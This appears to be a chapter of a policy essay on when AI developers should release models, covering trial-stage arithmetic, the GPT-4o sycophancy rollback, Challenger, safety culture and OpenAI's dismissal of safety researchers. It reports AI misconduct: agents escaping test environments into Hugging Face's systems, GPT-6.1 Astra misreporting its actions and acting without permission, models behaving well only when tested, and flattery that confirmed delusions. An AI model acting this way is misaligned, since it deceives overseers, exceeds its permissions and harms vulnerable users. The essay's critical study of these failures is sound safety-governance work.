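Karnofsky's proposal is easier to accept than releasing models early, because a company can easily rewrite a poor policy. The difference shrinks once the company relies on that policy to release a model. If a draft sets a threshold too high, nobody may find out until a model has done the harm the threshold should have prevented.

### The case against waiting for failures

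David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he led the drafting of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models. On October 3, 2026, he explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned. He argued that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without the necessary care, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that the company's approach to safety "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

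In an interview in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots. He objects to using it for agents, which are models that act in the world through other software. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes his warning that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and he argues that each failure becomes more serious as the models become more capable. His statement that the time for trial and error is over applied to a situation in which abilities grow so fast that companies can no longer safely learn from mistakes afterwards.

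Robinson wants AI companies to draw on the safety expertise of fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where layers of safeguards keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He also thinks scientists need a way to ensure that models make safe choices when unobserved before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* reports that he considers current tests too weak for this, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

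OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. That August, it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. It also told reporters that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before outsiders get it. These measures meet some of Robinson's requests. But OpenAI adopted many of them after its models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, which fits his complaint that it fixes problems after they appear.

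Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* observes that nuclear power and aviation learned much of what they know from disasters that killed thousands of people. Their history supports borrowing the lessons, which AI companies can do without going through similar disasters, but it also shows that careful industries learned from failure. Robinson's answer is that the failures he fears most are of a different kind. He wrote that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single meltdown.

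The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error cannot be used for dangers that would end humanity or permanently cripple it, because there would be no chance to learn from the error. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply this to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect that an AI much more capable than people, with goals its makers did not intend, would kill everyone. In their view, developers can practise on weaker systems, but their methods have to work the first time on a system strong enough to overpower humanity, which will differ from the ones they practised on. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach to repair after launch.

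This argument is hard to fault if its premises hold, but most of the disagreement is about them. OpenAI's case requires the steps between models to be small enough for developers to learn about the next model's failures from the current one's. Yudkowsky and Soares think the step that matters will be too large. The incidents of 2026 fit both accounts. Models escaped from their test environments and did limited damage, the kind of early warning that supporters of iterative deployment count on. But safeguards at leading companies also failed against models that are probably weaker than their successors. Neither side can point to a case in which developers heeded warnings about one generation and the next did something entirely new, and waiting for one would itself be trial and error.

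### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists have studied a closely related problem for 50 years. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher published a result on reversible choices, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar one in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Henry showed that someone who replaces an uncertain outcome with its average will take irreversible steps too often.

In an example with invented figures, a developer is considering publishing a model's weights, which would yield 100 units. There is a 1% chance that the model contains a flaw that would then cause a loss of 5,000 units, so the average loss is 50. Publishing now is worth 100 − 50 = 50 units on average. Publishing next year would yield only 90, because users would get the model later, so it is worth 90 − 50 = 40 on average. Based on these averages, the developer should publish now.

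Now suppose researchers will find out during the year whether the flaw exists. If it does, the developer will keep the weights private and gain nothing; if it does not, the developer will gain 90 units. Waiting is worth 0.99 × 90, or about 89 units. The averages did not reflect this because they left out the developer's ability to act on what it learns.

The conclusion depends on the researchers learning about the flaw while the developer waits. Jon Miller and Frank Lad pointed out in *Flexibility, Learning, and Irreversibility in Environmental Decisions* (1984) that some information comes only from going ahead. If nobody can discover the flaw until people use the model, waiting a year leaves the model's value at 40 units, and the developer loses 10 units without learning anything about the flaw.

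*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a technology that raises productivity across many industries but may turn out to be disastrous. Society learns about the danger over time, and each year without a disaster gives some reassurance. If the disaster comes, industries that have already adopted the technology may be unable to stop using it. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. If the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's productivity, a more productive technology can call for slower adoption. Without regulation, companies adopt too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage.

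In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans models a society that discovers AI's harms by using it, so slower adoption delays their discovery. This generally favours faster adoption, which lets regulators respond to harms sooner. The case is stronger if people can reverse adoption.

Each result holds for the kind of learning it assumes. Specialists can mostly use laboratory studies to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, so a delay lets them learn without exposing the public, and Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is closer to the truth. Laboratories can barely study whether lonely people come to depend on a chatbot, so Gans's assumption fits that question better. As models get better at recognising tests, his assumption fits more questions. Discoveries after release also become more dangerous, because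 a model that behaves well only under test will first misbehave among real users.

Gans's argument requires only enough use of a model to reveal the harm, and a small group of users may be enough for that.

### What a trial stage is worth

The model has the same 1% chance of a flaw that would cause a loss of 5,000 units at full scale, but the developer now runs a trial with a limited group first, where the loss would be 50. If the trial reveals the flaw, the developer repairs it before releasing the model more widely. If the trial misses it, the developer releases the model to everyone and the full loss follows.

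| Trial | Expected harm during the trial | Expected harm after full release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Reveals the flaw 90% of the time | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Reveals the flaw 10% of the time | 0.5 | 45 | 45.5 |

A trial that nearly always reveals the flaw reduces the expected harm by almost nine-tenths, while one that rarely reveals it reduces the harm by less than a tenth, even though both last equally long, expose the same people and look equally careful to the public.

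A trial that finds nothing wrong can also mislead. A clean result from the better trial lowers the chance that the model has the flaw from 1% to about 0.1%, but one from the poorer trial lowers it only to about 0.9%. The second result offers little reassurance, so anyone told that a trial found nothing should ask how likely the trial was to detect a flaw if there was one.

Whether a trial reveals a rare flaw depends heavily on how many people take part. If a flaw appears once in every million conversations and somebody always notices it, a trial needs about 105,000 conversations to have a 10% chance of revealing it, and about 2.3 million to have a 90% chance. If users report only one occurrence in ten, the trial needs ten times as many. A popular chatbot reaches that number very quickly, which is the best practical argument for wide release, but a few hundred selected testers may never reach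 it. Developers can partly make up for a small trial by searching for flaws they suspect, but this doesn't help them find flaws that nobody has thought of.

The trial also delays the model's benefits for users outside it. Staged release gave up 20 units of benefit in the earlier three-option example. If the trial here gives up the same amount, it is worthwhile only with more than a 41% chance of revealing the flaw. That threshold assumes a 1% chance that the flaw exists. If the chance is 0.1%, even a trial certain to reveal any flaw loses more than it saves. If it is 10%, a trial that reveals the flaw one time in 20 breaks even.

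### Conditions for tolerating incidents

More generally, suppose a flaw would cause harm *c* during a trial and *L* at full scale, and the trial has a chance *q* of revealing it. With a trial, the expected harm is the chance of the flaw times (*c* + (1 − *q*)*L*). Without one, it is the chance of the flaw times *L*. The trial therefore reduces expected harm when *c* is less than *q* × *L*.

Testers seldom know how likely a flaw is, but a developer can find out whether a trial would reduce harm without knowing this. The developer needs the probability only to decide whether the reduction is worth the delay.

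The rule gives four conditions for letting incidents happen in order to learn from them.

- **The harm is bounded.** If the flaw would cost 4,500 units even in a trial, a 90% chance of revealing it brings no reduction at all. A model that could copy itself out of the developer's control, or help one user to start an epidemic, may do as much damage in a small trial as in a general release.
- **The harm is visible.** Someone has to notice the failure and connect it to the model. Users complain about a chatbot that insults them, but someone who uses it to plan an attack will hide the fact.
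- **The harm is reversible.** Discovery helps only if the developer can act on it. If it finds the flaw 90% of the time but can then avoid only half of the full cost, perhaps because copies of the model are already in circulation, the expected harm is 28 units instead of 5.5.
- **The harm is quick to learn from.** If the flaw costs 50 units a week and takes 20 weeks to notice, the trial itself costs 1,000 and the expected harm rises to 15. If the developer ends the trial before the harm has had time to appear, it learns nothing and expects 50.5 units, slightly more than with no trial.

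The philosopher Robert Goodin set out a shorter list in *No Moral Nukes* (1980). He held that trial and error is appropriate only where errors will be small and people can recognise and correct them at once. He thought nuclear power failed on both counts, since radiation can do damage long before anyone sees it. Wildavsky's reply to such demands applies here too, because a developer cannot be sure before a trial that the harm will be small. The developer can still look for evidence that the harm might not be small. If tests suggest that a model could cause harm with no clear limit, the developer has to deal with that possibility before any trial begins.

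The conditions apply to kinds of failure, not to whole models. The same model may give bad recipes and be able to explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer can safely let users find the first failure but not the second, which specialists can work to exclude. This approach is close to what OpenAI's "irremediable" criterion implies and to the exceptions Wildavsky allowed for predictable dangers. It also narrows the dispute with Robinson to whether agents now have enough failures of the second kind that developers should stop learning about agents from use.

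The rule does not account for who bears the harm. A trial that reduces total harm may still place all the remaining harm on a few people who did not know they were part of a trial. A developer that tolerates incidents on these grounds owes those people at least a warning and a remedy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model supported outright delusions and destructive ideas. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

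OpenAI later acknowledged that some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests that decided a launch measured it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought that the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers' impressions.

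OpenAI responded quickly. According to the timeline Willison quotes, it changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the effect, and began restoring the old version on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the rollback was complete for free users by Tuesday and was due to reach paying users that day.

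The incident meets the condition on speed well, but the others only in part. OpenAI could withdraw the model, but not what the model had already told people. The harm in a typical conversation was slight. The danger was to a small number of users who were already unwell or about to make a serious decision, and nobody could put a limit on what flattery might lead them to do. The sycophancy was easy to see because users found it absurd and complained about it in public. Someone whose delusion the model had confirmed would have been much less likely to complain, and a milder version of the same fault might have lasted for months.

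The A/B test shows that a trial can be unlikely to reveal a flaw for reasons other than its size. People often like flattery, so a test that measured whether users liked the model would tend to score the fault as an improvement. Adding more users to the same test would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The training may have had the same bias. *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary on the forum of the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists a new training signal based on user feedback among the changes that probably made the model more agreeable.

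The safety framework would not have caught the problem either. OpenAI had updated it only ten days earlier to track biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and had decided to handle the risk of models persuading or manipulating people separately. That was defensible for a policy about catastrophes, but it left the decision on GPT-4o to the ordinary launch process, in which OpenAI gave the testers' doubts less weight than the scores.

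The four conditions would probably have allowed OpenAI to try the update on a small group, provided it was looking for sycophancy. They do not justify the actual release, because OpenAI's own testers could have told it much of what it learned from users that weekend. An incident is useful as a lesson only if the developer could not have learned the same thing with less harm. Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, made problems with a model's behaviour a reason to block a launch, and introduced an early phase of testing by users.

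OpenAI handled a later model differently, cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 after internal tests. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking users for permission. This time OpenAI had tests for both faults and found them without releasing the model to the public.

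## Building an organisation that acts on warnings

OpenAI's testers correctly sensed that something was slightly off about the GPT-4o update, but their doubts had little influence on the launch. Researchers have studied for decades why organisations with good information still make bad decisions, and one of their best-known cases is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

### How NASA got used to a warning sign

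On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would be too cold to seal in time. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and forecasters expected a much colder morning. NASA managers challenged the advice, and after a private discussion Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The next day a joint leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

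The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers who approved the launch had not knowingly broken the rules. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on several earlier flights, although the design did not allow for such damage. Each time, engineers and managers studied the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again, and each safe return made it seem more normal. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance".

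The burden of proof also shifted that evening. Thiokol's engineers, who were used to showing NASA that a launch was safe, now had to show that this one was unsafe, with very little data on cold launches. They objected repeatedly and were overruled. Kroll and colleagues conclude from this that permission to object is not enough.

An AI developer can drift in the same way. Suppose a model under test gets past a restriction and reaches the internet, but does no harm. After five such escapes, the team may stop treating them as failures. But if each escape had a 10% chance of causing serious harm, there would still be a 59% chance that all five caused none, so five harmless escapes are weak evidence of safety.

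### Organisations that look for bad news

The psychologist James Reason, in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), described a safe organisation as one whose managers know its current hazards. He thought this required a reporting culture, in which people are willing to report their own errors and near misses. They will report these only in a just culture, where they trust managers to punish recklessness but not honest mistakes. Reason also wanted a flexible culture, in which urgent decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank, and a learning culture, in which managers make changes in response to the reports.

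Another sociologist, Ron Westrum, sorted organisations by how they handle information. The examples in the right-hand column apply his types to an AI developer.

| Type | What happens to bad news | A tester reports that a new model hides its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological: people use information to gain power | Managers punish whoever brings it | Her manager asks who told her to run that test |
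| Bureaucratic: departments protect their rules and territory | It goes through the proper channels and often stops there | Her report waits because no department is responsible for that risk |
| Generative: people put the mission first | Managers ask for it and act on it | The launch team repeats the test that day and tells other teams |

A company can contain all three types. A former employee wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that the company had grown from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a year, and that its culture varied greatly between teams.

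From the 1980s, researchers also studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. Their staff treat small irregularities as problems to investigate, and everyone shares responsibility for safety, although it is clear who makes each decision. However, the researchers chose organisations with good records, so their work cannot show how many organisations with the same habits had accidents anyway.

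### Reporting and dissent

An engineer who accidentally connects a model under test to the internet should be able to report it in a few minutes without damaging her career, and she should learn what happened as a result. Some developers promise part of this. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft lets employees raise concerns about its safety framework anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation.

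Reporting fails when people expect punishment. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a US government audit suggesting that workers leave up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear discipline or the loss of bonuses. If reports fall while other methods, such as automated monitoring, find as many faults as before, people are probably withholding reports. American aviation reduces the fear by having pilots report to NASA, which removes their names, instead of to the regulator that can punish them. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

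An employee may also disagree with a decision before anything has gone wrong, and several American government agencies have channels for this. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of an objection from processes in which the two sides try to reach agreement. It considers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for "differing professional opinions" perhaps the most instructive example. At an AI developer, a tester who opposed a launch could write down her reasons, and someone outside the launch team would have to answer them before the launch went ahead.

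Fear has often kept people from using the government channels, and agencies have occasionally retaliated, though most formally forbid it. Dissent can also become a ritual. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a team member who played devil's advocate had little effect because the others knew the objections were not sincere.

One sign that dissent is failing is that people make their objections public only when they leave. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping AI systems under human control, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also reported that the company had dissolved his team. David Robinson's resignation in 2026 followed the same pattern. Outsiders cannot calculate a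 failure rate from such departures, because objections that a company settles internally do not attract the same attention.

Contracts can silence people even after they leave a company. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to give up such agreements and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts.

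### The power to stop a launch

Someone who notices a danger during a training run or a launch may not have time to persuade a manager. Toyota lets any assembly worker stop the production line, and large internet companies use a related practice called an error budget. A team agrees in advance how much downtime it will accept, such as 43 minutes in a 30-day month for a target of 99.9% availability. Once outages have used up the budget, the team delays new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can usually overrule this, but the company deliberately makes that difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

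Kroll and colleagues think the error budget works because leaders commit to it before they are under pressure to launch. A developer could likewise decide in advance that if a model deceives its testers in more than a set share of trials, the launch will stop until engineers have found the cause. The comparison is imperfect because downtime soon hurts the company, while a dangerous model may mainly hurt other people. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues expect outside pressure such as regulation to be necessary.

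Stop-work authority fails when each use of it starts a new argument about whether the rule applies. If nobody has ever stopped anything, or senior managers reverse every stop within hours, employees probably lack in practice the authority the policy gives them.

Safety staff need similar power over decisions that take longer. At an AI developer, the head of safety should be able to block a launch, have computing time for tests that the product teams did not request, and be able to go to the board. Reorganisations can weaken that position without any change in policy. In 2024, OpenAI reassigned the head of Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, and his successor stepped down the following year. OpenAI announced neither change when it happened, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

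OpenAI then placed its safety governance under a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders rotate every year. The company said this would combine continuity with fresh views. It could also mean that the person who has to resist a launch has had little time to build authority. But committees should be judged by their decisions, and OpenAI did cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after its tests found problems. If a developer's safety staff have never delayed a launch across many models, the developer has either been unusually lucky or has not given them real power.

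### Time to investigate and leaders who accept delay

Organisations often put schedules ahead of investigations. The operators at Chernobyl delayed their test until late at night because the power grid needed the reactor's output that day, partly to help nearby factories meet their quotas. As a result, a night shift ran the test without recognising how hazardous the reactor's condition had become.

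An AI developer under commercial pressure may not set aside time to investigate unexpected results. *Reflections on OpenAI*, written by a former employee, describes how a small team built Codex, a tool that writes software, in seven weeks. The team worked most nights and weekends, and five of them stayed up until 4 a.m. before the launch. The writer recalls this with pride and also says that more people at OpenAI worked on safety than outsiders assume. The account does not show that the pace caused any harm, but anyone who found a worrying result in the last week would have had little time to find out what it meant.

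A developer can protect time to investigate warnings by launching only when the investigation is finished, rather than on a fixed date. This practice has probably broken down if testing periods keep shrinking while launch dates stay the same, or if engineers regularly close reports without finding a cause. NVIDIA's framework provides for safety drills and for interviews in which engineering teams describe early signs of trouble, which could reveal problems before the final weeks leading up to launch.

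Acting on warnings depends on leaders who will accept a delay. Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank, ran an internal test that showed it was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank changed the assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later, in 2023, rising rates set off the run that destroyed it. An AI developer makes the same mistake if a model fails a safety test and managers lower the pass mark instead of delaying the launch.

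Leaders can also accept a warning but take years to act on it. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Reuters report, says OpenAI employees had warned for years about weak internal security, and that some warnings reached executives and the board. One concern was that too many people could read internal technical documents. In August 2026, OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers who run its production systems to security work, according to one of the report's sources. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access.

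### Whether a better culture means fewer accidents

Psychologists usually study safety culture by asking employees how their workplace treats safety, and they call employees' shared perceptions the safety climate. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined studies from mining, railways, the military and many other fields. A group's safety climate had a correlation of 0.51 with how safely its members behaved, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Group safety climate also had the strongest association with accidents and injuries of all the factors they examined. Individual safety knowledge correlated more strongly with safe behaviour (0.61), but its relationship with accidents was weak and not statistically significant.

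The figures for behaviour are probably too high, because in many of the studies the same employees rated both the climate and their own conduct. Surveys taken after an accident have another problem, because employees who have just seen a colleague hurt will probably think worse of their managers. Beus and colleagues therefore separated studies that measured the climate first from studies that counted injuries first.

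| What researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Group's safety climate and later injuries | −0.24 |
| Injuries and the group's later safety climate | −0.29 |
| Managers' perceived commitment to safety and later injuries | −0.30 |
| Perceived quality of safety procedures and later injuries | 0.19 |

The negative numbers mean that a better climate goes with fewer injuries. Accidents predicted later survey answers slightly better than survey answers predicted later accidents, so researchers who ignore the order of events can mistake an effect for a cause. But the climate still predicted later injuries. If climate and injuries both followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.24 would mean that 58% of groups with a below-average climate had above-average injuries, compared with 42% of the other groups. This difference is modest but useful to a company with many teams.

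Commitment from managers was the most reliable predictor of injuries. Groups with better procedures appeared to have more injuries, but this result comes from only four studies and the true relationship could well be zero. The difference between the findings for commitment and procedures still supports the IAEA advisers' view that good procedures are not enough on their own. The relationship between safety climate and later injuries also weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods, so a developer that surveys its staff once would learn little about the following years.

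Newer studies have not settled the causal relationship between safety climate and safety performance. *Enhancing hospital safety* found a strong association between the two, with a coefficient of 0.62, but still called for research that could establish causation. Underreporting would also tend to hide part of the benefit of a good culture, because a workplace where people are afraid to report injuries can look safer than it is.

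Rates of everyday injury are also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, and an independent panel later found that BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its dangerous processes were under control. A survey that predicts falls and cuts at a sawmill may not predict whether an AI developer will release a model that helps someone build a weapon. Developers could test this by surveying their teams regularly and comparing the answers with later incidents and near misses.

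### The limits of culture

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. In these systems, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can intervene. Adding safeguards may not help, because each safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, because no organisation could run them safely enough.

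General-purpose models share some of these features, since an update can change the behaviour of thousands of products at once. But staged release gives a developer more time to intervene. Perrow's argument is therefore a strong reason to design releases so that mistakes spread slowly, though somebody at the company still has to insist on the slower release. His argument is hardest to answer where the possible harm has no limit.

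Kroll and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, object that engineers treat culture like an operating system that a company can install. They still recommend protected dissent, independent critics and disaster exercises, but warn that none of these reliably reduces risk by itself. A strong culture makes it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but the decision will stand only if the airline has already accepted that it may lose money as a result. So an outsider should not take a developer's list of safety practices as proof of its culture without asking what happened when one of them was costly.

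### Why AI is a hard case

The risk researcher David Manheim thinks that AI companies will find it harder than airlines or nuclear operators to build a safety culture, mainly because people in AI disagree about what the risks are. Airline staff agree that a crash is the outcome to avoid. Balesni, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, has written that AI is more than 10% likely to kill everyone, while Kroll and colleagues think that such fears distract from the harm that existing systems do. They all want companies to heed warnings, but they would probably stop a launch for different reasons.

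Manheim also points out that pilots and reactor operators stay alert partly because they work close to the danger. Most AI risks are rare or lie in the future, and they often fall on people outside the company. Routines such as checklists reinforce a culture by giving people regular practice with known hazards, but few AI dangers suit a checklist. AI companies inherited their habits from universities, where few researchers worry about the consequences of their work, and from start-ups, which value speed. Cultures are hard to change once formed, and harder still when companies don't hire people who care about safety.

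Some of this has changed since he wrote it. In 2026, models got out of test environments at several companies, so employees now have real failures to investigate and rehearse. More than a thousand people, hundreds of them at OpenAI, signed a petition to slow development of the most advanced AI. These events gave employees more shared experience but did not settle which future dangers should hold back a model.

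Developers may find it easier to agree on which test results would stop a launch than on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Manheim suggests that companies look for future risks systematically, have people attack their systems to find weaknesses, and use outside audits. He adds that audits work best where people already care about safety, because people who don't will treat them as paperwork.

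### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning readable, which helps people catch misbehaviour. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

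On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began to investigate the leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that security staff then asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers a week after the phone checks. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

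OpenAI said the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat in *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It added that it forgives good-faith mistakes, which is close to the distinction Reason draws in a just culture. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

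The researchers deny leaking anything. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang still had access to an executive's email from earlier recruiting work, although she had asked OpenAI to remove that access. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself, but it has not publicly explained what she did wrong.

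The timing has added to the suspicion. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Turner, Scorah and Koch, who help AI whistleblowers, note that OpenAI dismissed the three two days after its president signed a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with independent evaluators. But the phone checks took place before he signed, so the timing does not show that the accord played a part in the decision. No published evidence settles whether confidential information left the company or why OpenAI dismissed them.

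OpenAI has good reason to guard its secrets. In October, the authorities arrested one of its engineers, whom they accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. But enforcing secrecy can also discourage honest reporting. By the researchers' account, OpenAI punished them for safety work. Even if OpenAI's account is right, its remaining employees do not know exactly what the three did, so cautious ones may avoid outside experts even when the rules allow contact. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. This evidence comes from one side, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether employees are reporting fewer problems.

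OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons not to publish its evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but argues that statements of support for open debate will not restore trust, because OpenAI would make them whatever it believed. He thinks employees need credible signs that raising concerns will not hurt their careers, such as actions that require a sacrifice from OpenAI. He also recalls Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. Two years later, Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had been raising similar concerns for years, which makes Aschenbrenner's warning look sounder but does not show why OpenAI dismissed him.

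Clearer rules would help even without a public account of the case. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic had announced such a rule when it agreed to give METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Under that rule, Anthropic's employees should share information with METR, except in certain categories such as the design of its models. They still could not pass on the kind of technical detail that appeared in The Information, but they could discuss an incident with METR without guessing what was allowed.

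A California law enacted in September 2025 forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to deal with it. It does not give staff the same protection if they take the information to a private evaluator such as METR or to a journalist.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its safety work from inside the company. Under Apollo's agreement, the assessors can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance,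 so for now an employee who is afraid of the company cannot raise a problem with them in private. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

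## Making the release decision

An employee who is free to report a problem with a new model also needs to know which problems would stop its launch. Leading developers explain this in safety frameworks, which are published policies on dangerous abilities, tests and safeguards. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers increasingly include them in reporting requirements.

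A developer that follows its framework identifies the harms that concern it, sets thresholds, tests the model, evaluates the safeguards, argues that they are sufficient and has somebody approve the release. The evidence can be unclear at every step, so a cautious developer decides in advance how it will respond to unclear evidence.

### Naming the harms

The dangers that appear most often in the frameworks are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research by doing the work of human experts. Beyond these, the lists differ. Google DeepMind also includes models that manipulate people and models that work against their developers' intentions. Cohere, a Canadian company, concentrates on more familiar abuses, such as malware and illegal discrimination.

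OpenAI tracks a harm only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. It puts dangers that do not yet meet these criteria into a separate category for research. In April 2025, OpenAI placed in that category models' abilities to act alone for long periods, undermine safeguards and deliberately underperform on tests. Fifteen months later, its agents escaped a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, which required abilities close to the first two.

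Measurability is a reasonable requirement, since staff cannot act on a threshold that nobody can test. But it tends to exclude the dangers that people understand least. A precautionary developer would keep a plausible and severe harm on the list and rely on cruder protection, such as cutting off internet access, until it could test for that harm. OpenAI has since moved in this direction with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers some risks from models that get around human oversight while the company's own staff are using them.

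No list is complete, so a developer also needs a way to stop a launch for a reason not on it. OpenAI created such a mechanism after the GPT-4o rollback, and it later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for dishonesty and overreach, which its tracked categories do not cover.

### Setting capability thresholds

For each harm, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. Developers base these thresholds on ability rather than actual harm because they can test ability before release. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks.

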